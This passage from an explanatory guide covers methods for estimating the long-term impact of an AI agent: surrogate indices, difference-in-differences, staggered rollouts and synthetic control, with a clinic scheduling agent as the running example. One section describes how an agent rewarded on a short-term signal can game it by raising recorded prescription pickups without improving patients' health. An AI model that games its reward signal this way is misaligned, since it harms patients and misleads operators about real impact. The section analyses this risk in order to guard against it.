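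The results for launch decisions are more informative. The index identified 65% of the changes that had a significantly positive effect after 63 days. Of the changes it favoured, 79% had such an effect and none had a significantly negative one. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable if shortening tests lets Netflix run about 53% more of them. This makes sense for a company with plenty of ideas to test, but a health service deciding about one agent has no other experiments to make up for a wrong answer.

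More elaborate surrogates can do better. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix researchers used 123 past tests to compare the company's existing decision metric with a new combination of short-term metrics. The combination performed better, and Netflix adopted it.

The workshop's participants did say that reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to content quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two such reversals. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality checks, which mainly let through more clickbait and pages built to show ads. After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, and most other measures of their activity were also higher. After two years, they were less active than everyone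 else. YouTube made the opposite change and ranked tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of users who didn't get the change.

The size of an effect can change a great deal over time even if its direction doesn't. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners of the internet radio service Pandora. Each listener stayed on a fixed advertising schedule for 21 months, and the heaviest schedule delivered more than twice as many ads as the lightest. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month experiment would have shown. At Pinterest, by contrast, the effect of notification badges on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%, so no single factor would have correctly converted the short-term effect to the long-term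 one in both cases.

Effects on different outcomes in the same experiment can also stabilise at different speeds. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect of ads on listening took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

The workshop's view that reversals are rare is only limited reassurance. Participants acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams usually stop experiments with very bad early results, so nobody learns whether those effects would have reversed. The platforms' outcomes are also mostly things users do every day or week, whereas hospital admissions are infrequent. The simplest surrogate for the clinics would be admissions in the first three months. Even if the agent reached its full effect on the first day, the service would need about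 28,000 patients per group to detect it from three months of admissions, compared with 7,060 from a year. The workshop paper lists infrequent events among the cases where the short-run metric performs poorly and other signals may do better.

### Choosing discounts at the Boston Globe

Yang and colleagues tested a surrogate index against outcomes that arrived later. They wanted to know which of the *Boston Globe*'s digital subscribers should get a discount to stop them from cancelling. In August 2018, they cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They picked the 806 at random, but gave people who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance of being picked. The early signals were six months of revenue and of reading in 20 sections of the website.

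The researchers used the index to design a rule for choosing who gets the discount. The rule selected 21% of subscribers, and they used the index to estimate a gain of $40 per subscriber over three years, with a 95% confidence interval from $10 to $75.

An index-based rule for an 18-month horizon earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than a rule fitted later to the actual 18-month revenue, with an interval from $24 less to $5 more. Rules designed to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts. An index that used only the first month of signals did no better, presumably because subscribers had not yet seen the price go back up.

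In 2019, the team tried six offers in a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers. They estimated the total gain from both experiments at $4–5 million over three years. That figure is a projection from the index, which they checked against real revenue only at 18 months.

Choosing whom to treat is also easier than measuring impact. A rule for offering discounts works as long as the index has the right sign for each kind of subscriber. If the index shows a gain of $40 where the true gain is $10, offering the discount is still the right choice, but an operator who reports the $40 as impact overstates it by a factor of four.

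### Treatments that continue

The Globe's discount ended after eight weeks, but a scheduling agent keeps calling patients. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that a surrogate index estimates the wrong effect when treatment continues like this. The historical records describe patients who never had the agent, so an index fitted to them predicts what will happen to patients with a given signal at three months if nobody calls them afterwards.

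The difference can be large when the calls work gradually. Suppose that without the agent, 10% of the patients taking their medication stop each month and 15% of the others start again, which keeps the share taking it at 60%. With the agent, only 5% stop and 20% start again, so the share rises to about 72% after three months and 79% after twelve. If the calls ended after three months, the share would fall back to 61% by month twelve. The index predicts as if the calls had ended after three months, so it misses nearly all of the agent's effect in the second year. It can also overestimate the effect, for example if patients grow tired of the calls and start ignoring medical advice.

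Tran, Bibaut and Kallus simulated a video subscription service in which the treatment lasted between 1 and 120 periods. The true effect grew with the length of the treatment. An index based on the first two periods gave the same estimate for every treatment length, equal to the effect of a one-period treatment.

Their alternative estimates the month-to-month changes from the experiment itself. In the example, the analyst would estimate the 5% and the 20% from the agent's patients and the 10% and the 15% from the comparison patients, then repeat each month's step as often as needed. This doesn't require historical records, and the agent's effect doesn't have to occur entirely through the early signals. The method assumes that a patient's recorded condition this month contains everything relevant to the next, and that the agent's effect on these monthly changes stays the same. When Tran and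 colleagues left an important part of the users' condition out of the data, the method badly underestimated the effect. Their tests all use simulated data, so they show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold for real patients.

### When the agent optimises the surrogate

An operator who rewards the agent for improving a surrogate index would get feedback after three months instead of two years, but the index may then predict the late outcome less reliably. It is based on old records of patients whose habits formed without an agent working to change this particular signal.

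Suppose a platform finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and therefore sends everyone a notification every 7 days. More people are then active on day 7, but their activity that day no longer predicts well whether they will stay. One workshop participant called this problem "metric gaming".

Suppose the clinics record a patient as taking her medication if she has collected her latest prescription by the three-month check. The agent finds that calling patients two days before the check raises the recorded share from 60% to 90%. The index predicts 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 = 16 admissions per 100 patients, or 3 avoided. But if the extra 30 patients per 100 collect the tablets and don't take them, admissions stay at 19. The patients recorded as taking their medication now have about 18 admissions per 100 instead of 15, but the service won't know this until the late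 outcomes arrive. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If the agent's reward depends on the three-month signal, training favours the easiest way of raising it, and prompting a patient to collect a prescription is easier than changing her habits for good.

A subtler version of this problem arises when the agent picks the action with the best prediction out of many, even if no single action is a trick. Suppose the agent tries 100 ways of scheduling calls, each of which actually avoids 1 admission per 100 patients, and the index's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest overestimate among the 100 schedules averages about 2.5, so the schedule the agent picks will be predicted to avoid about 3.5 admissions per 100 patients, on average. Larger experiments would not help, because the errors come from the model and not from having too few patients.

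The Globe experiment shows that optimising an index can still work, but the researchers optimised once and chose only who should get a particular discount. An agent that can vary the timing, wording and frequency of thousands of calls has many more ways to raise the signal without improving the outcome.

Operators can make this harder by choosing signals that are difficult to change without changing the outcome, such as a blood test result instead of a collected prescription, and by measuring them on dates the agent can't predict. They can also keep some of the agent's choices random and refit the model as new data arrive. Yang and colleagues built random choices into their second experiment for this reason. They found some evidence that relationships in the data had shifted since the first experiment, so they used only the newer data to design the next rule.

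Refitting the link between the index and admissions still requires admissions data, and checking whether the index predicts the agent's effect still requires a long holdout. Even with a holdout, the admissions data will always lag behind the current version of the agent. Rewarding the agent for the gap between the groups also creates a risk that it will make the comparison group's signals worse.

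## Comparing changes between groups (difference-in-differences)

Many operators launch an agent without randomly choosing whom it will serve. The health service may have started in one region because the managers there asked for it, and two years later it is too late to set up a holdout. Difference-in-differences can still provide a baseline by using the change in a group the agent does not serve.

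### Two regions and two dates

Over two years, annual admissions per 100 patients fall from 22 to 19 in the region where the agent works, and from 20 to 19 in a neighbouring region without it.

| Admissions per 100 patients | At the start | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's region | 22 | 19 | −3 |
| Comparison region | 20 | 19 | −1 |

Both regions end at 19, so a comparison of the final figures suggests that the agent achieved nothing. A before-and-after comparison credits it with 3 admissions avoided. Difference-in-differences assumes that the agent's region would also have fallen by 1, which gives a baseline of 22 − 1 = 21 and an impact of 21 − 19 = 2. The same calculation in one line is:

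estimated impact = (22 − 19) − (20 − 19) = 2

In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) subtract in the opposite order, later minus earlier, so their formula gives −2 for the same data. The result is the effect on the treated group, not the full-deployment effect.

Even with many patients, this estimate is less reliable than a trial of the same size. If a hospital in the comparison region tightens its admission rules, the change affects every patient there at once, and the analyst can't separate that effect from the agent's impact. Roth and colleagues point out that the usual standard errors require many independent treated and comparison groups, and here there is one of each.

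### Parallel trends

The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without the agent both regions would have changed by the same amount. Constant differences between the regions don't bias the estimate. If patients in the agent's region are older and always have 2 more admissions per 100, the subtraction removes that difference. The assumption fails when something other than the agent makes the regions change by different amounts.

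One such cause is the choice of where to launch. If the service picked a region because admissions had just jumped to 22 from their usual 21, admissions there would probably have dropped back by 1 anyway, on top of the general fall of 1. The true impact would then be 1, not 2.

Trying to fix this by using only comparison clinics that also had 22 admissions at the start can make the estimate worse. Suppose clinics in the agent's region normally have 22 admissions, while those in the comparison region normally have 20. The comparison clinics that started at 22 were having a bad year, and two years later they are at 19 like their neighbours. They have fallen by 3, the same as the clinics in the agent's region, so the estimated impact is zero when the true one is 2. Matching on past outcomes makes sense if the service chose its clinics because of those outcomes, but not if the two groups have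 different normal levels.

The parallel trends assumption also depends on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose the comparison region had gone from 10 admissions to 8, while the agent's region went from 22 to 19. Subtracting 2 from 22 gives a baseline of 20, so the agent's region avoided 1 admission. Taking 20% off 22 gives a baseline of 17.6, so it had 1.4 extra admissions. The four figures aren't enough to tell which baseline is right. The two calculations differ less when the groups start at similar levels, such as 20 and 22, where they give 2 and 1.9 admissions avoided.

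When no single comparison region is convincing, two may at least give a range. Suppose admissions fell by 3 in the agent's region, by 0.5 in one comparison region and by 1.5 in another. If the analyst can argue that, without the agent, admissions in its region would have fallen by between 0.5 and 1.5, then the agent reduced them by between 1.5 and 2.5.

### Reading an event-study plot

The service can use an event-study plot to check whether the regions moved together before the agent's launch. The plot shows the gap between the groups in each period, minus the gap in the last period before the launch.

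| Year | Agent's region | Comparison region | Gap | Point on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before launch | 23.1 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| One year before | 22.4 | 20.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Launch year (agent not yet running) | 22.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| One year after | 20.5 | 19.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Two years after | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The launch year's point is zero by construction, so it provides no evidence. The two points to its left are close to zero, as they should be. A line that already sloped downwards before the launch would suggest that the agent's region was improving faster for other reasons. The points to the right of the launch year show the estimated effect growing from 1 admission avoided to 2.

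Flat points before the launch on an event-study plot support the parallel-trends assumption but can't prove it. Roth and colleagues repeat an example about boys' and girls' heights, which rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. On an event-study plot, bar mitzvahs, which Jewish boys have at 13, would appear to cause the boys' extra growth.

The check can also miss a real trend. Suppose the agent has no effect, but the gap between the regions shrinks steadily both before and after the launch. If the estimates are equally precise in both periods and a test would detect the shrinking gap only half the time before the launch, the analyst will also find a significant "effect" half the time after it, rather than the usual 5% of the time. In simulations based on papers in three leading economics journals, trends that the standard test would catch half the time often produced a bias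 as large as the papers' estimated effects. Analysts who go ahead only when the test finds nothing may add to the bias, because they are more likely to go ahead when chance has hidden the trend.

### Anticipation and contaminated starting figures

The starting figure has to come from before the agent affected anything. If nurses hear about the launch six months early and put off home visits for the agent to schedule later, admissions might rise from 21 to 22 just before it starts. Difference-in-differences then overstates the agent's impact by 1. If the region instead spends those months training its nurses and admissions fall early, the method understates the impact. The service can avoid both errors by taking its starting figures from before the announcement, but the parallel-trends assumption then has to hold for longer. A spike just before the launch could also reflect the bad year that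 led the service to choose the region, and the plot looks the same either way.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, an evaluation of AI software that writes medical notes in emergency departments, has a more basic problem because its "before" figures include clinicians who were already using the software. After the main rollout, users finished their notes 3.55 hours sooner than non-users. In the "before" period, two or three clinicians in a pilot had finished theirs 8.61 hours sooner. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one gives +5.06 hours, as if the software slowed people down, although the result was not significant (p = 0.337). The paper attributes this to the tiny pilot group, but a larger pilot would not have helped, because subtracting a gap between users and non-users removes part of the effect that the evaluation was meant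 to find.

### How large a departure would overturn the result

Parallel trends rarely holds exactly, so it is more useful to ask how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed a method for this. It limits the departure after the launch to a multiple, M, of the largest departure before it:

yearly drift after launch ≤ M × largest yearly drift before launch

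In the table above, the gap between the regions moved by 0.2 in one year before the launch and by 0.1 in the next, so the largest drift is 0.2. With M = 0, parallel trends holds exactly and the impact is 2. With M = 1, the gap could have drifted by up to 0.2 a year without the agent, or 0.4 over two years, so the impact is between 1.6 and 2.4. The range first includes zero at M = 5, the breakdown value. For the impact to be zero, the gap would have to have drifted by an average of 1 a year after the launch without the agent, five times the largest drift before it.

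These figures leave out sampling error. The full method includes it, which widens the range and lowers the breakdown value. *Mixtape-Exercises-Violations of PT*, a teaching exercise, applies the full method to the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The confidence interval for the increase in insurance coverage is 2.6 to 5.8 percentage points at M = 0, 1.3 to 7.1 at M = 1, and 0.3 to 8.1 at M = 1.5, and it includes zero at M = 2.

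Drift accumulates, which makes effects on slow outcomes harder to establish. If the agent's effect stayed at 2 admissions for another two years, the four-year estimate would break down at M = 2.5 instead of 5. *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (2019), an earlier version of Rambachan and Roth's paper, found this pattern in a study of a tax cut for French restaurants. The first-year rise in profits held under a wide range of assumptions, but the estimate after four years was more fragile.

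The data can't show which value of M is reasonable. A region with three quiet years before the launch will have a high breakdown value, even if its largest hospital is about to close. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method so that the analyst can give some earlier periods more weight than others, for example if one included an event that could happen again. The analyst still has to judge what could happen in the next two years.

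### Staggered rollouts

Most operators introduce an agent in stages, so there is no single launch date. Economists have usually analysed such rollouts with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is admissions at clinic i in year t, αᵢ is the clinic's usual level, φₜ is whatever affects all clinics that year, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. D is 1 if the clinic has the agent that year and 0 if not, and β is the estimated effect. With two groups and two dates, β equals the difference-in-differences. With several start dates, *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that β is a weighted average of every two-group, two-date comparison in the data. In some of these, the comparison group is made up of clinics that already have the agent.

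Suppose the agent avoids 1 admission per 100 patients in a clinic's first year and 2 in its second, and that nothing else changes. Two equally large groups of clinics get it a year apart:

| Admissions per 100 patients | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early clinics (agent from year 2) | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Late clinics (agent from year 3) | 20 | 20 | 19 |

Between years 1 and 2, admissions fall by 1 at the early clinics and don't change at the late clinics, which correctly gives 1 admission avoided. Between years 2 and 3, the late clinics get the agent and their admissions fall by 1. Admissions at the early clinics also fall by 1, because the agent's effect there is still growing, so this comparison gives zero. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that in a rollout of this shape, the regression takes the simple average of the two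 comparisons. The regression therefore estimates 0.5 admissions avoided, although the agent never avoids fewer than 1.

The early clinics' second-year effect enters this average with a weight of −½:

1 × 1 + ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = 0.5

A larger second-year effect lowers the regression's estimate. If that effect were 4 instead of 2, the estimate would be −0.5, which would mean that the agent causes admissions, even though it prevents them in every clinic and every year.

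None of this happens if the agent reaches its full effect immediately and stays there. The early clinics would then be flat between years 2 and 3, which would make them a good comparison even though they have the agent. But an effect on hospital admissions may keep growing for years, and the early clinics would keep improving while the regression uses them as a comparison. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) adds that negative weights are common when the data include few periods before treatment, or periods in which almost everyone is treated. A fast rollout to every clinic produces data with both features.

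Adding a third group of the same size that never gets the agent raises the regression's estimate to 1, but only because the second-year effect now has a weight of zero. The estimate still excludes the long-run effect, which is usually the one the operator wants to measure.

In real data the contamination can be substantial. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) breaks down one such regression for US minimum-wage increases. Comparisons with states that had already raised their minimum wage carried about 20% of the weight and averaged −0.006, while comparisons with untreated states carried about 57% and averaged +0.006. The gap between these averages doesn't measure the error alone, because the two sets cover different states and lengths of exposure.

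Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by choosing the comparisons themselves. They estimate a separate effect for each group g, defined by its start date, in each period t:

ATT(g, t) = (change in group g from period g − 1 to t) − (change in clinics without the agent over the same periods)

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. The comparison clinics are either those that never get the agent or those that have not got it by period t. Suppose the example also has a third group that stays at 20 throughout. For the early clinics, the estimates are then 1 admission avoided in year 2 and 2 in year 3. For the late clinics, the estimate is 1 in year 3. The analyst chooses how to average these estimates. For a slow outcome, averaging by time since each group got the agent makes sense, and gives 1 admission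 avoided after one year and 2 after two.

The method needs clinics that don't yet have the agent to compare against. Without the third group, every clinic has the agent by year 3, and the second-year effect can't be estimated. A service that wants to know the effect after two years has to leave some clinics without the agent for two years after the first ones start. If it also chooses the order at random, it has good reason to expect parallel trends, which it wouldn't have if it started with the keenest clinics.

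### Coding agents in open-source projects

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used a staggered design to study autonomous coding agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. It counted a software project as treated from the first month an agent submitted a change to its code. Most projects started using agents within a few months of each other in 2025. The main sample was 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, matched to 606 others that used the same programming language and had similar activity in previous months.

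The researchers fitted a model to the months without agents and used it to predict a baseline for the months with them, which is what each project would have done without agents. Like Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, this approach never uses already-treated projects as comparisons. It measures change from the average of all earlier periods rather than only the last one, which can make the estimate more precise but requires parallel trends to hold for longer.

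Projects made 36% more commits (saved sets of changes) per month after adopting an agent, and added 77% more lines of code. The increase in commits was largest in the first month, at 111%. Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose more slowly: it was up 21% in the first month and about 49% five months later. A one-month evaluation would therefore have captured the largest gain in speed but less than half of the added complexity. In another 117 projects that already used AI tools in their code editors, agents had no clear effect on output, but complexity rose by 43%. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the AI code editor Cursor, also found a short-term gain in speed and a lasting rise in complexity.

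The estimates of speed are probably too high. Projects chose when to adopt an agent, and a team may well adopt one as it starts a burst of work. The first treated month also contains at least one submitted change by definition. The researchers also kept only treated projects with at least ten agent submissions, which excludes those that tried an agent and then became inactive. They did not require later activity from the comparison projects.

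The complexity result has different weaknesses. In the projects with earlier AI tools, complexity was already significantly higher two months before the agent arrived, and Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning. They also adjusted for the number of lines of code, which agents increase. Roth and colleagues warn against adjusting for anything the treatment can change, because the treatment then changes the baseline too.

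Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers and found that successive AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, had a much larger effect on commits, 180%. This doesn't contradict the 36%, because the study covered several generations of tools and followed people instead of projects. The gains were much smaller for finished software than for commits, which is another reason not to treat commits as the final outcome.

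### Spillovers onto the comparison region

Difference-in-differences also relies on the no-interference assumption. Suppose the agent leaves the comparison region short of nurses. Without the agent, admissions there would have fallen from 20 to 19. The shortage adds 1.5, so they rise to 20.5 instead.

estimated impact = (22 − 19) − (20 − 20.5) = 3.5

The agent still avoids 2 admissions per 100 patients in its own region. The 1.5 admissions per 100 that it causes next door raise its estimated benefit by the same amount. If the regions are the same size, the agent's true net effect across both is only 0.25 admissions avoided per 100 patients.

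The checks described above would not detect this. The spillover starts when the agent launches, so the event-study points before the launch are still flat. With M = 1, the range for the impact is 3.1 to 3.9, which excludes the true value of 2.

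## Building a comparison from several untreated units (synthetic control)

Difference-in-differences works badly when no other region would have changed in step with the agent's region. Synthetic control instead compares the agent's region with a weighted average of several untreated regions, with weights chosen so that the average reproduces the agent's region's past. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, lists gun laws, minimum wages and immigration among the subjects economists have studied this way. Researchers have also used the method to audit carbon-credit baselines.

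### Finding the weights

1. Choose a donor pool of untreated regions that resemble the agent's region. Leave out any that started a similar programme or had a large shock of their own, such as a hospital closure.
2. Give each donor a weight. No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to one. Choose them so that the weighted average matches the agent's region as closely as possible in the years before the launch.
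3. Apply the same weights to the donors' admissions after the launch. The result is the baseline.
4. Subtract the observed admissions from the baseline.

With two donors and a single past year, the calculation is short:

| Admissions per 100 patients | Weight | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 0.6 | 20 | 19 |
| Donor B | 0.4 | 25 | 24 |
| Synthetic region | | 22 | 21 |
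| Agent's region | | 22 | 19 |

The baseline is 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 24 = 21, so the agent avoided 21 − 19 = 2 admissions per 100 patients.

Real applications match several characteristics at once, such as admissions in different years, patients' ages and income. The weights then solve this problem:

minimise Σₕ vₕ (xₕ − Σⱼ wⱼxₕⱼ)², with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Here xₕ is the treated region's value for characteristic h, xₕⱼ is donor j's value, and wⱼ is donor j's weight. Each vₕ sets how much characteristic h counts. Analysts often choose the vₕ so that the resulting mix predicts past admissions well.

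The limits on the weights prevent extrapolation. If the agent's region had 27 admissions, no weighted average of A's 20 and B's 25 could match it. A regression could, by giving A a weight of −0.4 and B a weight of 1.4, but then a rise in A's admissions would lower the baseline. Abadie recommends against using the method when the best available mix fits badly.

In the table both donors fall by 1, so difference-in-differences would also give 2. The methods differ when regions respond differently to the same event. Synthetic control allows for this with a factor model, here in a simplified form:

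Yᵢₜ = δₜ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ

Y is admissions without the agent in region i and year t, δ is whatever affects all regions equally, and ε is noise. The number of heart patients per 100 patients is μ, and each of them adds λ admissions that year. Suppose δ is 15, λ is 0.5 and there is no noise. If region A has 10 heart patients per 100, B has 20 and the agent's region has 14, then their admissions are 20, 25 and 22.

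A new heart drug then cuts λ to 0.4. Admissions fall to 19 in A and 23 in B, and would have fallen to 20.6 in the agent's region without the agent. Difference-in-differences gives a baseline of 21 with A as the comparison and 20 with B. Both are wrong because parallel trends would have required λ to stay the same. The synthetic region gives the correct baseline, 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 23 = 20.6, because the mix, like the agent's region, has 14 heart patients per 100.

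### Why the past record has to be long

A long record of admissions can make up for the analyst not knowing how many heart patients each region has, or that heart patients matter. In a single year, a region with 20 heart patients per 100 might also have 22 admissions because its other patients are healthier. The mix of A and B would match its admissions that year but fail to predict its response to the drug. Over fifteen years in which heart admissions rose and fell, the mix could keep matching the region's admissions only if it had a similar share of heart patients.

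With a short record, the weights may fit noise instead, which is called overfitting. If the only year on record had 22 admissions instead of the usual 21, the baseline will be 1 too high. In a ten-year average, one such year adds only 0.1. A large donor pool makes overfitting worse. With three years of records and 40 donors, some mix of donors will often match all three figures almost exactly, even if its regions have little in common with the treated one.

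One check is to choose the weights using the first half of the past record and see whether the mix predicts the second half. This doesn't test how the regions would respond to something new. If a pandemic arrives after the launch and the record contains nothing like it, the weights were chosen without any information about which regions it would hit hardest.

Even when the synthetic version fits well, a modest effect may be too small to detect. If the gap between a region and its synthetic version usually moves by 2 admissions from year to year, an analyst can't distinguish an effect of 2 admissions from normal variation.

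### California's tobacco programme

The best-known application concerns an outcome that took more than a decade to develop. In January 1989, California raised its cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and began spending the money on health and anti-smoking campaigns. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated the effect on cigarette sales, using 19 years of earlier data. It excluded states that had started large tobacco-control programmes or raised their cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, which left 38 donor states.

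In 1988, Californians bought 90 packs of cigarettes per head, compared with an average of 114 in the donor states and about 92 in the synthetic California. The synthetic California was 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut, and the other 33 states had weights of zero. Sales then fell faster in the real California than in the synthetic one. The gap averaged almost 20 packs a year from 1989 to 2000 and reached about 26 packs by 2000, so an evaluation after two or three years would have missed most of the eventual effect.

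An earlier regression study estimated the reduction at about 14 packs in 1997, while Abadie and colleagues estimated 24. They attribute part of the difference to the earlier study's comparison group, which was the rest of the country, including states that had copied California.

The data end in 2000 because many more states adopted anti-smoking measures around then and could no longer be used as donors. AI agents may spread much faster than tobacco laws. If most neighbouring regions buy a similar agent within a year, the health service will run out of donors before its two-year result is available.

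The weights depend only on data from before the launch, so an operator can publish them before anyone knows the outcome, which for the clinics would be two years ahead. Nobody could then try several donor pools and report the one that makes the agent look best.

### Placebo tests

With one treated region, the usual standard errors help little, because the main uncertainty is whether the mix of donors would have kept tracking the region. Abadie and colleagues measure this uncertainty by pretending that each donor received the treatment, building a synthetic version of it from the other regions, and recording the gap between the two after the launch date. These gaps should reflect only noise and poor fit, so if the treatment had an effect, the treated region's gap should stand out among them.

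Some donors have no good match. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of any state in the pool, so no average of other states could reproduce them, and its large gap after 1988 meant nothing. The test therefore compares each region's gap after the launch with its gap before:

r = (typical gap after launch) / (typical gap before launch)

p = (number of regions with r at least as large as the treated region's, including itself) / (J + 1)

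J is the number of donors, and the typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap. California had the largest ratio of all 39 states, so p = 1/39, or 0.026.

The p-value is the probability of such an extreme result if every state had been equally likely to get the programme. California wasn't chosen at random, so the p-value is a benchmark rather than the result of a randomised experiment. With J donors, it can't be smaller than 1/(J + 1). With only donors A and B, the health service could never get a p-value below 1/3, however well the agent worked. It would need at least 19 donors to reach 5%.

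### Synthetic difference-in-differences and Bayesian time series

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, combine the two methods. Their donor weights only have to make the mix move in parallel with the treated region, not match its level. They also weight the past years, favouring those that best predict the donors' later outcomes, and add a penalty that spreads the weight over more donors. The estimate compares changes:

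estimated impact = (fall in the agent's region) − Σⱼ wⱼ (fall in donor j)

Each fall is measured from the weighted average of past years, so a region with 27 admissions is no longer a problem. If A and B both fall by 1, the region's baseline is 26.

For California, Arkhangelsky and colleagues' November 2020 draft reports average reductions of 27.4 packs with difference-in-differences (standard error 16.4), 19.8 with synthetic control (7.7) and 13.4 with the combined method (7.6). They argue that the combined estimate is often more credible when it differs from synthetic control. If so, the evidence for the tobacco programme is weaker than the placebo test suggests, because 13.4 is less than two standard errors from zero. All three methods used the same 39 states and years, so switching from difference-in-differences to the combined method was enough to halve the estimate.

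Most people fit Bayesian structural time series with *CausalImpact*, which the tutorial *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R* describes as fitting a time-series model with the donors as predictors. The model can also include the treated region's own trend and seasonal pattern, which helps with monthly admissions that peak every winter. The donors' coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one, so the model lacks synthetic control's protection against extrapolation.

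The result is a probability distribution for the baseline instead of a single figure. If the 95% interval for the baseline runs from 19.5 to 22.5, the agent avoided between 0.5 and 3.5 admissions. If the trend can drift in the model, this interval widens every month after launch, which is a serious drawback for an outcome that takes two years.

### When the agent affects a donor

All of these methods assume that the agent leaves the donors alone. Suppose it books nurses who used to work in region A, and admissions there rise to 20.5 instead of falling to 19. The baseline becomes 0.6 × 20.5 + 0.4 × 24 = 21.9, and the estimated impact rises from 2 to 2.9. The error is the harm done to A multiplied by A's weight, 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In general:

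estimated impact = true impact + Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ

where sⱼ is the number of extra admissions the agent causes in donor j. Difference-in-differences with A as the only comparison would have included the full 1.5. Mixing donors dilutes the error, but a good fit before the launch still can't rule it out.

If nurses in A copied the agent's methods and admissions there fell, the error would be reversed and the agent would look less useful than it is. Abadie and colleagues worried mostly about this kind of error in California, because anti-smoking sentiment could have spread to the donor states. Cross-border shopping would instead make the tax look more effective than it was. When Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks, purchases fell in the city and rose in neighbouring areas, according to *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025). An analyst who used those areas as donors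 would overstate how far the tax reduced drinking. Abadie and colleagues cite evidence that long distances kept such shopping low in California. But Nevada borders California and has a weight of 0.234, so every extra pack per head sold there because of the tax would add about a quarter of a pack to the estimated reduction.

### Dropping exposed donors or modelling the spillover

Dropping region A leaves only B, which gives a baseline of 24 and an estimated impact of 24 − 19 = 5, much further from the truth than the contaminated estimate of 2.9. Comparing changes instead of levels would give the right answer here, since B fell by 1, but not in the earlier example, where B had more heart patients and fell by 2.

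The donors most similar to the treated unit are often its neighbours, which are also the most likely to be affected by the treatment. In a study of how German reunification changed West Germany's income per head, Austria had the largest weight, 0.42. Abadie notes that reunification may have diverted demand and investment from Austria to East Germany. If it did, the study understated how much reunification reduced West Germany's income per head. An analyst can see how much dropping such a donor worsens the fit, but usually doesn't know the size of the spillover.

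Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, keep the exposed donors and correct for the spillover, using Austria as their example. The analyst also builds a synthetic version of each exposed donor, which can include the treated unit. Suppose a third region, C, is too far away for the agent to affect and goes from 18 admissions to 17. An equal mix of the agent's region and C matches A's starting level of 20. Two years later, that mix has 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 17 = 18 admissions, so A's 20.5 looks like a rise of 2.5. This is too high, because the agent lowered admissions in its own region, which is half of the mix.

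Call the admissions avoided in the agent's region x and the extra admissions in A y. The two contaminated estimates then give two equations:

x + 0.6y = 2.9

y + 0.5x = 2.5

The solution is x = 2 and y = 1.5, the true values. The service also learns how much harm the agent did in the neighboring region, which it needs to know before extending the agent to more regions.

The correction is exact only if the mixes would have kept tracking both regions and the analyst has correctly identified which donors are exposed. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (Cao and Dowd, 2019) also estimates the direct effect and the spillovers together, and provides a test of whether the assumed pattern of spillovers is right. In the paper's simulations, its method beat existing ones when the unexposed donors were very different from the treated unit, as B is here. The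 paper also found evidence of spillovers in the California data, so the original estimates probably contain some error from them.

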